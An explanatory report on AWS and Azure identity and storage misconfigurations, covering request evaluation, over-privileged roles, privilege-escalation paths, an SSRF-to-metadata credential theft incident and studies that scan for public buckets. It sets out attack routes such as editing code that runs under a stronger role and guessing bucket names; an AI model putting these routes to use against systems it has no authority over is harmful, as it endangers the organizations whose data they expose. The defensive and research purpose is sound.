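# Cloud identity and storage misconfigurations in real organizations, and whether tests of AI attackers include them

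## How do cloud permissions work, and what counts as a misconfiguration?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a provider that owns and runs the hardware. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A customer's staff and programs send requests to the provider, and the provider's software grants or refuses each request according to settings that the customer controls. A cloud misconfiguration is a setting that lets someone do more than the customer intended.

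Four such weaknesses cause much of the worry. Organizations give people and programs more permissions than their work needs. They leave stored files open to the public. They fail to retire old access keys, which are long-lived secrets that programs use to sign in. And they link their staff directory to the cloud with too few safeguards to stop an intruder in one from getting into the other.

The same weaknesses matter when researchers measure how well AI systems can hack. Researchers often place AI agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks and defence, to see how far they get. Many of these ranges imitate servers that a company runs itself rather than an account with a cloud provider. How well results from one setting apply to the other depends on how much the two differ, and the first difference is how a cloud decides who may do what.

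### The control plane, and why a password works from anywhere

A firewall separates the inside of a traditional office network from the outside. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025), a study of tools for mapping permissions in AWS, contrasts this with the cloud, where the permission system controls access instead.

The control plane is the provider's programming interface, through which customers create and change resources and permissions. They use it to start a machine, add a user, or make a new storage bucket (a named container for files). packetmischief.ca's *IAM is the perimeter* (2023) explains that on AWS, this interface is reached through addresses on the public internet, outside the private network that the customer rents. So are the functions for reading or deleting stored files. A customer can put a firewall around its rented machines, but that firewall does not filter requests to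 the interface that can delete them.

Valid credentials work from anywhere unless a rule forbids it. AWS gives two ordinary examples in which nobody breaks through any defenses. In the first, a developer signs in, moves to a coffee shop and keeps working over public Wi-Fi while the session is still valid. In the second, a developer emails a machine's credentials, and anyone who obtains them can read the company's data from their own network.

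Customers can write the missing rule. AWS's *Secure access keys* recommends policies that accept a key only from expected networks. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* explains how to tie a cloud machine's credentials to that machine, which customers have been able to do since at least 2023. But many AWS services act on a customer's behalf from Amazon's own networks, and a blanket restriction would block them too. AWS therefore advises customers to restrict only the identities whose credentials a thief is most likely to obtain and misuse, so even a careful customer may have many credentials that work from any network.

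### Principals, policies, roles and keys

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud service that controls which person or program may do what to which resource. A principal is any identity that can make a request to the cloud, such as a user, a program or a role in use. A policy is a document that lists allowed or forbidden actions. Customers can attach a policy to an identity ("this user may read these files") or to a resource ("these users may read this bucket"). According to AWS, a policy has no effect until someone attaches it.

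A principal needs a credential to prove who it is. An access key is a secret that lets a program sign in to a cloud service until someone revokes it. Anyone with a copy has the same access as its owner. A temporary credential does the same job but expires within minutes or hours, so a stolen one is less useful to an attacker.

Temporary credentials usually come from roles. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. In AWS's *IAM roles*, each role has two policies: a trust policy, which names the principals that may take on the role, and a permissions policy, which defines what they can do with it. A user who takes on a role gives up their own permissions until they leave it. A session can last up to 12 hours, or up to one hour if the user took on the role through another role.

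AWS recommends roles for nearly all uses, but it lists some exceptions that need long-term access keys, such as WordPress plugins, some third-party tools, and emergency access when the normal sign-in system is down. An access key is therefore a misconfiguration when it stays active after it is no longer needed or ends up where strangers can read it, not simply because it exists.

### How AWS decides one request

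The procedure below is Amazon's. Microsoft and Google have their own rules, and the details do not carry over. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives the overall order (identify the sender, collect the facts, apply the policies), and AWS (2025) sets out the individual checks. Somewhat simplified, they run as follows:

1. AWS establishes who is asking. Its storage service, S3, can skip this step, because it accepts some requests from anonymous users.
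2. AWS collects the context of the request, such as the action and the resource, and works out which policies apply.
3. It looks through all those policies for an explicit denial. A single one ends the matter, whatever the other policies allow.
4. It checks the limits that the customer's organization has set across many accounts at once. These limits grant nothing. They only cap what other policies can grant.
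5. It looks for a permission, either in a policy on the resource or in a policy on the identity. Within one account, either is usually enough.
6. It checks any cap on the particular identity or session.
7. If no policy has granted the action, AWS refuses it.

Let I be the set of actions that the identity's policies allow, R those that the resource's policies allow, L those that fall within every cap, and D those that any policy explicitly denies. The permitted actions are then ((I ∪ R) ∩ L) \ D. In other words, an action is permitted if either side allows it, it falls within every cap, and no policy denies it. This rule has exceptions. The root user, the identity that comes with the account, starts with full access instead of none. A bucket policy that names a user directly can also allow actions that a cap on that user would otherwise block. And when a request crosses from one customer account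 to another, both accounts have to allow it.

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) gives the example of a user, Carlos, who may do anything in his own bucket but whose policy denies him access to every bucket with "log" in its name. AWS lets him save a file to his own bucket but not to a log bucket. It would block the log bucket request even without the explicit denial, because no policy allows him to write there. But if a colleague later granted him access to all buckets, the denial would still keep him out of the log buckets.

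AWS denies access by default, so an excess permission nearly always exists because somebody granted it, often by attaching one of the provider's ready-made policies. Nguyen and colleagues describe these policies as deliberately broad to suit many customers. AWS also combines the permissions granted on the identity with those granted on the resource, so reading an identity's policies is not enough to know what it can do.

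### A web application that reads one bucket

Suppose a company's web application shows photographs stored in one bucket. AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* describes the proper way to give it access. An administrator creates a role with a trust policy that lets only cloud machines take it on, and a permissions policy that allows only reading from the photo bucket. A developer starts a machine to run the application and assigns the role to that machine. When the application requests a photograph, AWS finds no rule denying the request and a rule allowing it, so it sends the file. AWS would refuse a request to delete the photograph or open the company's payroll bucket, because no rule allows either action.

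The application gets its temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that the cloud machine can query. The service replaces them before they expire, so nobody has to store a key on the machine. Its weakness is that it can check only that a request came from the machine, not why it was sent. The older of AWS's two versions returns credentials in response to a simple request. The newer one, according to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*, requires the program to open a session with a different type of request and then present the resulting token, which lasts at most six hours and works only on that machine. A machine may accept both kinds of request unless the customer requires the newer version.

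An administrator who is in a hurry, or does not know exactly what the application will need, might instead give the role permission to use every bucket and several other services. The role is then over-privileged, meaning that it holds permissions the application does not need. The photographs still load, no test fails and no user complains, which is a large part of why such settings last.

An unneeded permission can do harm when another flaw lets an intruder use it. AWS describes a case in a guide for incident investigators, with log entries from September 2025. A web application had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make the application fetch an address they choose. The intruder used it to get the credentials of the machine's role from the older metadata service, then tried to create a new user with a name resembling "admin". AWS refused because the role lacked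 permission. Six minutes later the intruder signed in to the account's web console, which did not ask for a second factor. Within another hour and a half, the intruder was sending prompts to an AI model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running such models, at the customer's expense. The role had permission to use Bedrock, but the customer confirmed that it had no business reason to.

AWS concludes that the newer metadata service alone would have stopped this attack at its first step. With a tighter role, the intruder would still have had valid credentials, but in the photograph example they would have opened only one bucket of photographs. Good permissions mainly limit how much an intruder can get. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, Nguyen and colleagues write, an attacker used credentials from a cloud machine's role to retrieve data from about 106 million customer records.

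Roles can also allow privilege escalation, which means using the permissions one has to obtain greater ones. In an example from AWS's guide to machine roles, Alice is allowed to start machines and work with buckets, but not to manage users. If she is also allowed to assign any role to a machine she starts, she can pick a powerful role, log in to the machine, collect the role's credentials and use them to manage users. Each of her permissions looks harmless on a list. The same guide gives a sample policy that lets a user assign any role to a machine before it explains the danger and offers a narrower policy, so a busy reader might copy the first one and stop there.

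### Who can open a bucket

A new S3 bucket is private. Its owner can make it public through a bucket policy or through an access control list, an older and simpler form of permission that can also apply to single files. Block Public Access, a group of settings described in AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, overrides any public access that either one grants. A customer can turn it on for one bucket, an account or a whole organization, and the strictest setting applies where these levels differ. It doesn't remove the public permissions, so an old public policy takes effect again if someone turns the block off. According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, a security guideline, the block is on by default only for buckets created on or after 28 April 2023.

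Some buckets are public on purpose because they hold the pages of a website. An access list that admits all "authenticated users" also counts as public, because the phrase covers anyone with an AWS account, not just the owner's staff. AWS presumes that a bucket policy is public unless it limits access to something fixed, such as a named principal or a range of internet addresses. That range can contain up to about 16.8 million addresses before AWS calls the policy public. A count of public buckets can therefore include some that are public on purpose and omit some that strangers can reach.

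### Two directories

Most organizations had a list of their staff long before they had a cloud account. For many of them, that list is in Active Directory, a Microsoft system that stores user accounts, computers, printers and other devices in a tree. Educative's training course *Microsoft Entra ID* dates it to 1999, as part of Windows 2000 Server. Active Directory checks users' identities and controls what they may use on the office network. It is an "on-premises" system, meaning that it runs on the organization's own servers and network.

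Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud directory, formerly called Azure Active Directory. The old name misled people, because Entra ID is a separate service from Active Directory. Microsoft explains that every organization that subscribes to Azure or Microsoft 365 automatically gets its own Entra ID directory, so even a firm that wanted only email and office software has a cloud directory to look after. The directory's most powerful role, Global Administrator, goes automatically to whoever set it up. Microsoft also notes that an organization can synchronize Entra ID with its existing Active Directory, so that employees have one account for both. This is called hybrid identity, in which an on-premises directory and a cloud directory share accounts or trust each other's sign-ins. AWS will also accept a sign-in from a company's own directory and give the employee a role and temporary credentials. In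 all these arrangements, the security of the cloud account depends partly on the security of the company's own servers.

### Settings, defects and who has to fix them

A misconfiguration is a setting that the customer could change today, whereas a software flaw is a defect in a program that remains until a patch is written and installed. In the web application example, the over-privileged role and the use of the older metadata service are misconfigurations, and the request forgery is a software flaw. The intruder needed all three to reach the AI models, so the incident is hard to file under one cause. The same difficulty affects statistics on the causes of break-ins.

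AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers responsible for some software flaws as well as for their settings. Amazon is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for what it puts on top, and how much that is depends on the service. On a rented machine, the customer has to patch the operating system and its own applications as well as configure the firewall, so the customer was responsible for fixing the request forgery flaw. With a storage bucket, Amazon runs everything underneath, and the customer is responsible only for its data and the permissions on it. As a customer hands more of the work to the provider, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be misconfigurations.

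Some misconfigurations come from default settings. A customer who created a bucket in 2020 and had never heard of Block Public Access did not really choose to leave it off, and one could fairly say that Amazon chose for them. Amazon changed the default in 2023, which suggests that it saw some merit in this argument. These cases still count as misconfigurations because the customer could have changed the setting, but a misconfiguration is not always a sign of carelessness.

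A patch for a software flaw is the same for everyone who runs the program, and public catalogues assign numbers to many known flaws, so outsiders can track who has fixed them. But an over-privileged role exists in one customer's account and has no catalogue number, and whether its permissions are excessive depends on what that customer needs. Most figures on misconfiguration therefore come from security companies that scan their own clients' accounts, and each company decides for itself how many permissions are too many and how old a key must be to count as old.

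## How often do cloud identities have more permissions than they need?

No policy document records which permissions a role's work requires, so security companies estimate this from activity logs. They compare the permissions an identity holds with those it has used over a stated period, commonly 60 or 90 days. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) calls the difference the permissions gap.

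The permissions gap is the set of permissions an identity holds but did not use during the period, while the real excess is the set it holds but does not need for its work. The two differ whenever an identity holds a permission that it needs but did not use.

### A worked example

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a real task-list application on AWS with five small programs, one each to create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in a single database table. All five share a policy with six permissions, but each needs only one, so 25 of the 30 permissions granted (83%) are excess. An intruder who took over the listing program could also alter or delete every task.

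Yeboah-Duako and Datta got these numbers by analysing the application's code, but a security company usually has only the logs. If nobody deletes a task for 90 days, the logs contain uses of only four permissions, and the gap comes out at 26 of 30, or 87%. That count wrongly includes one permission, which the delete program cannot work without. The percentage can therefore be roughly right while the list of excess permissions is unsafe to act on. An administrator who removed everything unused would discover the error when somebody next tried to delete a task. With a program that restores backups or closes the year's accounts, the failure would come at a much worse time.

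The measure can also understate the problem, because it usually counts kinds of action without accounting for which resources they apply to. If the photo application from the previous section could read every bucket in the account but only read one, the measure would show no gap, because the application had used its "read" permission. Of the 789 applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed, 354 (45%) had a policy that allowed some action on any resource in the account.

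### How harmless permissions combine

A count of unused permissions also treats them all alike, although some matter mainly because of the further access they lead to. In the previous section, Alice gained power by assigning a strong role to a machine she had started. A shorter route doesn't require assigning a role. Suppose a developer, Maya, isn't allowed to open the payroll bucket, but she can edit a reporting program that runs with a role that can read it.

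```
Maya --may edit--> reporting program --runs with--> reporting role --may read--> payroll bucket
```

If Maya changes the program to copy the payroll files to a place she can open, AWS will let the program read them because the request comes from the reporting role. In effect, she has all of the role's permissions, and so does anyone who steals her credentials. The permissions gap here could still be zero, because Maya needs to edit the program every week and the role needs to read payroll data every night.

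Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, a study they have since revised, sort such routes in AWS into five types. An identity can:

- grant itself more permissions;
- get another service to change permissions on its behalf;
- join a group or take on a role that has more;
- change code that runs with someone else's permissions, as Maya does;
- create or reset someone else's credentials.

A manual review of more than 14,000 AWS operations found 219 patterns by which permissions can pass from one type of identity to another. Forty-two of them involve changing code.

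Their software, also called TAC, treats an account as a graph. Each identity is a point, and an arrow from a to b means that b can receive a's permissions. An arrow is on if the permissions already pass along it, and off if somebody would first have to do something. The search starts from an identity that an intruder might control and a permission the intruder might want:

1. For every arrow that is on, the software adds a's permissions to b's. If A(x) is the set of permissions that x holds, the new A(b) is A(b) ∪ A(a). It repeats this until nothing changes.
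2. It checks which of the remaining arrows the intruder's identity could turn on with the permissions it now has.
3. It turns one on and goes back to the first step. If the wanted permission reaches the intruder's identity, the account has an escalation path.

In the payroll example, the arrow from the reporting role to Maya is initially off. Her permission to edit the program can turn it on, and on the next pass she gains permission to read the payroll bucket.

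Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three publicly available tools, PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining. On 500 artificial accounts, each with an escalation path, the three missed 12%, 20% and 26% of the paths. On a public set of 31 very small cases, they missed 29%, 32% and 39%. Hu and Khurshid also obtained two real company accounts from a security startup. The paths in these accounts take an intruder five or more steps, and all three tools missed them. TAC missed no paths in any of the tests.

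PMapper would miss Maya's route because it follows only chains in which users and roles sign in as one another. Pacu and Cloudsplaining miss some paths because they look for known tricks from a fixed list (21 in Pacu's case) and generally do not join several together. TAC's perfect score deserves some caution because a language model wrote the 500 artificial accounts, working partly from the same earlier research that Hu and Khurshid used to define their five types. Every account contained a path, so the tests could not reveal false alarms. The two real accounts show that existing tools can fail on real configurations, but they are too few to show how often.

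These tools also need to read the whole configuration, which some customers do not want to show an outside auditor. Hu and Khurshid built a second version that is given only the identities a customer chooses to disclose and queries the customer about their permissions. The customer may decline to answer. With at most 100 queries, this version missed 27% of the artificial cases, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. It found both real cases within 60 queries.

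Nguyen and colleagues point out that most tools for mapping permissions start with one set of credentials and work out what its owner can do. An intruder who has stolen two sets may be able to combine them to do something that neither allows alone, and a tool that examines each set separately will miss this.

Even a complete map of the paths would not show whether anyone is using them. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) reports 207 pairs of tests in an AWS research account. Both runs in a pair had the same policy and surroundings, but one imitated normal work and the other an attack. A score based on the policy alone could not distinguish them, while a score that also used activity logs ranked the suspicious run higher in 200 of the 207 pairs. Each run's urgency was set by a fixed formula rather than a human analyst,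 so the result mostly confirms that logs contain information that policies lack.

### Figures from 2026

Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study is unusual because it measures which permissions applications need instead of which ones they use. It covers 789 applications that run on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. In 376 of them (47.7%), the policy granted permissions that the code did not need. The median application held nine permissions and needed one.

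The study found that 99.65% of the permissions across all applications were unnecessary, but a minority of applications held most of those permissions. Developers can write a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every action in a service or even every action in AWS. The 184 applications with wildcards held an average of 2,878 permissions each, which works out at about 98% of all the permissions in the study. The other 605 held about 15 each, and 62% of those were unnecessary, which is a better guide to the ordinary case.

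Yeboah-Duako and Datta found permissions that allow escalation in 93 of the 789 applications, but only 19 of those needed them. The other 74 make up about 9% of the 789. The abstract gives this share as 18.8%, but the counts do not support that figure and are more useful. The sample also limits what the study can show about companies, because it consists of public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least ten stars (a user's mark of approval). Private company systems may have fewer or more unneeded permissions.

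Figures for real organizations come from vendors. Tenable, a security company, analyses data from its customers' cloud accounts. According to its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 18% of organizations have roles that Amazon's AI services can take on and that carry critical or high excessive permissions. As with Maya's reporting program, whoever controls what the AI service runs may be able to use the role's permissions. If the 18% refers to all organizations, as the wording suggests, the share must be higher among those that have any roles these services can take on.

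Tenable's companion article, *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), reports that the excess permissions reach the critical level in 13% of organizations. It also reports that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building machine-learning models, and 70% of those for Bedrock agents are idle. Tenable calls these roles abandoned, and most of them may be. But the article doesn't say how long a role must go unused to be counted, so the figures could include roles that a team uses twice a year to retrain a model.

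A customer can let a supplier or contractor take on a role by naming the outside account in the role's trust policy. Tenable also found that in 53% of organizations, outside accounts can take on roles with critical excessive permissions, and that 14% of organizations expose more than three-quarters of their cloud resources this way. An intruder who breaks into such a supplier may be able to use the role to reach the customer's resources without breaking into the customer separately.

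Neither of Tenable's two summaries includes the number of organizations or a definition of "excessive", so the percentages are hard to compare with anyone else's. The 37% figure is also doubtful. The article gives it as the share of human identities with critical excessive permissions, compared with 52% of non-human ones, but a chart caption gives it as the share of over-privileged non-human identities that are inactive.

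Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) uses September 2026 data from thousands of organizations that buy the company's monitoring or security products. Among its AWS customers, 96% use AWS Organizations, a feature for running several accounts as a group. One account, the management account, controls the others. Datadog advises against running ordinary machines in the management account, because one compromised machine there can lead to the compromise of every account in the group. The report found that 14% of organizations do this, up from 9% in 2025.

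That is a count of machines in the management account, and some of them may have tightly limited roles or none. It matters because a permission that would be slightly excessive in an ordinary account can be disastrous in the management account. The rise from 9% to 14% could reflect new customers as well as worse habits.

### Where "1%" and "99%" come from

Two older claims still circulate. Microsoft reported in 2023 that cloud identities use 1% of their permissions, and its *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) and *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) have similar figures. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2022 that 99% of cloud identities have too many permissions.

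| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organizations | More than 90% of identities use under 5% of their permissions |
| Unit 42, 2022 | Over 680,000 identities in 18,000 accounts at 200 organizations | 99% of identities have permissions unused for 60 days or more |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Identities use 1% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds during 2023 | Identities use 2% of their permissions |

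Microsoft's percentages depend heavily on administrators. In the 2023 report, more than half of all identities had access to every permission and every resource. An administrator who holds 10,000 permissions has to use 100 different ones to reach 1%, and few jobs involve that many. The percentage can also fall while the administrator's work stays the same. If the provider adds services that bring the total to 12,500 permissions, using 100 is only 0.8%. Microsoft's count of permissions across the main clouds did grow, from about 40,000 to 51,000 in a year.

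The 1% average is also hard to interpret because over 60% of the identities in the 2023 report had been inactive for 90 days, and Microsoft does not say whether the average includes them. The remedy for an idle identity is to delete it, while an administrator who uses 100 of 10,000 permissions needs a narrower role. The average does not show how common each case is. It is easier to interpret the report's narrower finding that over 70% of AWS accounts had at least one machine with access to every storage bucket.

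Unit 42's 99% has the opposite weakness. Its definition would count an identity that used 49 of its 50 permissions as over-privileged, just like an idle administrator. The figure is probably true, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how large the excess is. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* repeats the 99% and attributes it to an analysis of "more than 680,000 identities". That matches the 2022 sample, so the company appears to have reused the old result without its date.

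Sysdig, another security company, also used to publish the share of permissions in use. Digitalisation World's *Companies prioritise convenience and speed over security* gives the figure as 2%, down from 10% in the previous year's report. Organizations are unlikely to have become five times worse in a year, so a change in Sysdig's customers or method probably explains some of the drop. The measure now seems to be getting less attention. Datadog's 2026 report has no figure for permissions used, and neither does Morin (2026), *Cloud security has hit its human limits*, which summarizes Sysdig's own 2026 report. Morin does mention that people own only 2.8% of the accounts Sysdig analysed, while the rest belong to programs and machines. A "1%" or "2%" in a recent presentation may therefore describe 2022 or 2023.

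### Why excess permissions last

As with the photo application, nobody complains about a permission that a program does not need. There are also more specific reasons.

Ready-made policies are one reason cloud identities have more permissions than they need. Unit 42 found that policies written by cloud providers grant 2.5 times as many permissions as those written by customers, and that most customers prefer the ready-made ones. The provider can also change them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read the contents of stored files to the policy for its own support service. AWS had meant to allow access only to information about the files, and customers had no say in the change.

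Developers take similar shortcuts. Nearly nine in ten of the applications in *Permissions on the Loose* had one policy for all their programs, which is less work than writing one for each. Applications also commonly keep permissions they don't use. One held 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In another, 517 of 570 permissions were for installing new versions of software, which the application's own programs did not do.

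Many identities also have no clear owner. Microsoft's 2024 report contrasts employees, who have start and leaving dates in several company systems, with program identities, which can slowly fall out of use without anyone noticing. Developers sometimes write a program's identity directly into code, so deleting it may break something unexpected. It is therefore reasonable for an administrator to leave an old role alone, even if that's bad for the company.

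### Does automatic trimming help?

To help with this, AWS offers IAM Access Analyzer, which can read the activity logs of a user or role and write a policy to match (*Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer*). According to *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025), the policy may be too strict, and administrators may have to loosen it. The analyzer also reports unused permissions, but Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* notes that it does not remove them. The customer still has to decide whether to remove them, and worry about breaking something.

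In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a tool that trims an AWS role's policies in less than a minute. To test whether trimmed policies keep working, they trimmed them using only some of the logged requests and found that the new policies also allowed the rest. This is good evidence for routine work but weaker evidence for rare actions, because a request that occurs once a year may be missing from both parts of the log.

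Reading the code avoids that problem, since the delete program's code includes the deletion whether or not anyone has used it lately. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested their trimmed policies on 31 functions from four applications, both on AWS and on a simulated version of it. Technical problems kept some functions from running, but only one broke because it had lost a permission it needed. It made a request through another company's code, which their analysis could not follow. They also tried actions that the new policies should forbid, and every attempt failed.

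*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes a more cautious method, in which software leaves the old policies in place and generates an extra one. A request has to satisfy both the old policy and the new one. The researchers chose this method because policy language is so complicated that editing the originals might have introduced mistakes. It should also make it easier to restore permissions, because an administrator can remove the extra policy if something stops working.

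There is less evidence from whole organizations. Microsoft reported that the share of programs' identities that were inactive fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and credited its own permissions-management product. Customers who had used the product since 2022 also improved by 21 points on Microsoft's index of permission risk. Both results are encouraging, but Microsoft had no comparison group, and customers who buy such a product probably care more than most about the problem. None of these studies measured whether removing unneeded permissions reduced break-ins or the damage from them.

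Removing unused permissions would also leave Maya's path to the payroll data open. She uses her permission to edit the program, and the reporting role uses its permission to read the payroll bucket, so neither would be removed. To close that path, the company would have to control who can change a program that handles payroll data, perhaps by requiring a second person to approve each change.

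## How many storage buckets are open to the public, and what do they expose?

Anyone can download files from a public bucket without credentials, whereas an intruder needs credentials to exploit an over-privileged role. Estimates of the share of buckets that are public range from about 1.5% to 16%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers find buckets and which permissions they count.

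### How a bucket becomes public

Policies and access control lists are the two kinds of permission that can open an S3 bucket. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) point out in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* that one policy can match many files, whereas a list applies only to the bucket or file it is attached to. One line in a policy can therefore make a million files public. A list can leave a single file open in a bucket that otherwise looks closed, which is easier to overlook.

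The owner can also share a file through a signed link, which carries proof that someone with access created it. Anybody who has the link can fetch the file until the link expires, including strangers who find it on a public web page where an employee pasted it. The bucket itself stays private, so a search for public buckets won't find it, and Block Public Access doesn't stop the link from working.

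Amazon's Block Public Access overrides public permissions through four settings. Two make AWS reject new public access control lists and new public policies. The other two make AWS ignore existing public lists and stop honoring public policies for people outside the owner's account. If all four are on for a whole account, a developer who tries to make a bucket public gets an error message, and the public loses access to buckets that somebody opened years ago.

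### Listing, reading and writing

A public bucket may let anyone list the names of its files, read their contents, or write to it by adding or replacing files. The owner can grant any of these permissions without the others.

File names alone can reveal sensitive information. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) found a defense contractor's bucket whose files they couldn't open, but they could see hundreds of document names, which revealed a good deal about the company's operations. Other buckets let strangers read files but not list them, so a stranger needs to know a file's exact name to read it.

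Public write access to a bucket can harm visitors to websites that load files from it. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* site mined cryptocurrency on visitors' computers because strangers could overwrite files in the site's bucket. Continella and colleagues checked 5,196 websites that loaded files from S3 and found 191 open to this kind of tampering. Thirteen of these relied on buckets that no longer existed, so anyone could have created buckets with the same names and supplied the files.

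Some owners also let strangers change a bucket's permissions, so its other access restrictions no longer protect it. Continella and colleagues found 101 buckets that strangers could not read but whose access lists they could change. An attacker could give themselves read access, copy the files and then restore the original list.

### Scanning from the outside

No public directory of buckets exists, so the hard part of finding them is coming up with names. Anyone can test a name. S3 gives one reply if no bucket has that name, another if the bucket is private, and a list of files if the bucket is publicly listable. An early scan by the security company Rapid7, described in ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*, covered 12,328 buckets and found 1,951 (16%) public.

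Continella and colleagues worked on a larger scale between February and June 2018, and got their names in three ways:

- They generated 8.6 million guesses from short combinations of characters, English words and pairs of words, sometimes dropping or doubling a letter. These led to 132,686 real buckets.
- They searched records of internet address lookups, which security companies collect and which sometimes contain bucket names. This added 105,307 buckets.
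- They looked for links to buckets on popular websites, which added 2,468.

Anyone could list the files in 34,145 of these 240,461 buckets (14.2%). The researchers then sampled up to 30 files in each listable bucket and checked whether S3 would let them download each file, without downloading it. They found readable files in 27,492 buckets (11.4% of the total). To test write access, they tried to save a short text file that explained the problem and how to fix it. This worked in 6,599 buckets (2.7%). The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts, and its introduction gives lower ones for all three.

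Cable and colleagues thought such guesses were too simple, and borrowed a method from password cracking. Suppose a known bucket is called "harbor-backup-2019". Their software records the pattern (word, hyphen, word, hyphen, number) and counts the words and numbers that people use. To make a guess, it picks a pattern and fills in the parts, choosing common ones more often. It tests the guesses, adds any real names to its examples and starts again. About 2% of the guesses from their best version were names of real buckets.

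Adding names from lookup records, search engines and other scanners brought the total to 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them. The paper gives this share as 13%, but 173,000 is about 8% of 2.1 million.

The percentage of buckets that are public depends heavily on how researchers found their names. In Cable and colleagues' study, 25% of the buckets found through Bing were public, compared with 12% from their largest set of lookup records and 5% from their best name-guessing software. The higher share from Bing makes sense because search engines index pages that people link to, and people mostly link to things that others can open. None of these samples is random, so none of the percentages can be applied to all buckets.

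### What guessing misses

Guessing bucket names works poorly when they contain long random strings. Of the names that Cable and colleagues collected from lookup records and search engines, 29% were a single random string. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) explains that some applications generate such names automatically for temporary storage. Lookup records reveal some of these names, so an obscure name doesn't guarantee that a public bucket stays hidden.

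The buckets that guessing misses may also be the more dangerous ones. Cable and colleagues called a public bucket vulnerable if it held files with sensitive-looking names or let strangers change its contents or permissions. Vulnerable buckets were twice as likely as other public ones to have hard-to-guess names. They concluded that the 2018 method had greatly underestimated the problem, partly because over 99% of the real names it guessed had only three or four characters. But they tested a reconstruction of that method, built without knowing all its settings. In the original study, single dictionary words produced 93% of the successful guesses and short character combinations less than 4%, so the criticism may apply more to the reconstruction than to the original method.

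Anonymous scans also miss buckets that are open to every AWS user but not to anonymous visitors, and count them as private. According to Censys' *It's Raining Buckets*, this setting has led to large exposures.

Strangers look for open buckets. Cable and colleagues set up 35 decoy buckets with each of the three providers in October 2020, and the first unsolicited requests arrived within a day. Amazon took four months to warn them that their buckets were public, and the other two providers sent no warning. Nobody tried to write to the decoys, although anyone could have. In 4,769 real buckets, about 3% of the public ones, strangers had left files warning the owner that anyone could write there. The paper counts these buckets as exploited, although the strangers were trying to help. Nearly half of the owners kept uploading files, apparently without noticing the warnings.

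The newest large scan counts open buckets but doesn't give the percentage of all buckets that are open. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) used an index of open buckets kept by the search service GrayhatWarfare. In January 2024 the index listed 453,296 buckets, of which 70% were Amazon's, 16% Google's and 12% Microsoft's. Because the index leaves out closed buckets, it can't show whether Amazon's customers are more careless or just more numerous. The total had been 647,673 in July 2023 and 416,693 that September. Owners close buckets and open new ones, and the service removes entries on request, so a change in the total is little evidence that public exposure is becoming more or less common.

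### The view from inside customers' accounts

A security company with access to its customers' accounts doesn't have to guess bucket names. It also sees private buckets, including ones nobody has ever looked up or linked to, and the percentages of public buckets it reports are much lower.

| Source | Buckets examined | What counts as public | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, reported by ITPro | 12,328 found by scanning | Open to the public | 16% |
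| Continella and colleagues, 2018 | 240,461 found by scanning | Anyone can list the files | 14% |
| Cable and colleagues, 2021 | 2.1 million found by scanning | Anyone can list the files | 8% |
| Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) | Those of over 600 customers | Policy allows an action without conditions, or list grants full control to everyone or to any AWS user | 2% |
| Datadog, 2024 | Those of thousands of customers | Policy lets anyone read every file, and no block prevents it | 1.5% |

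Datadog's definitions also lower its figures. Its 2024 count reasonably leaves out buckets that use Amazon's website feature, because their owners meant to publish them. It also ignores access control lists, so it misses buckets that somebody opened file by file. Companies that pay for monitoring may also take more care than others. The fall from 2% to 1.5% doesn't necessarily reflect an improvement, because the 2022 definition didn't exclude buckets with a public policy that a block overrides.

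### Did safer defaults help?

New S3 buckets were already private when Continella and colleagues did their scan, so somebody must have opened each public one. Opening a bucket by mistake has since become harder. Amazon introduced Block Public Access as an option in late 2018 and began turning it on for new buckets in April 2023. Microsoft's equivalent applies to a storage account, which can hold many containers (its name for buckets). Microsoft has blocked public access by default on accounts created after November 2023, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). Google lets customers block public access for a bucket, a project, a folder or a whole organization, but Tafani-Dereeper describes this as a policy customers apply, not a default.

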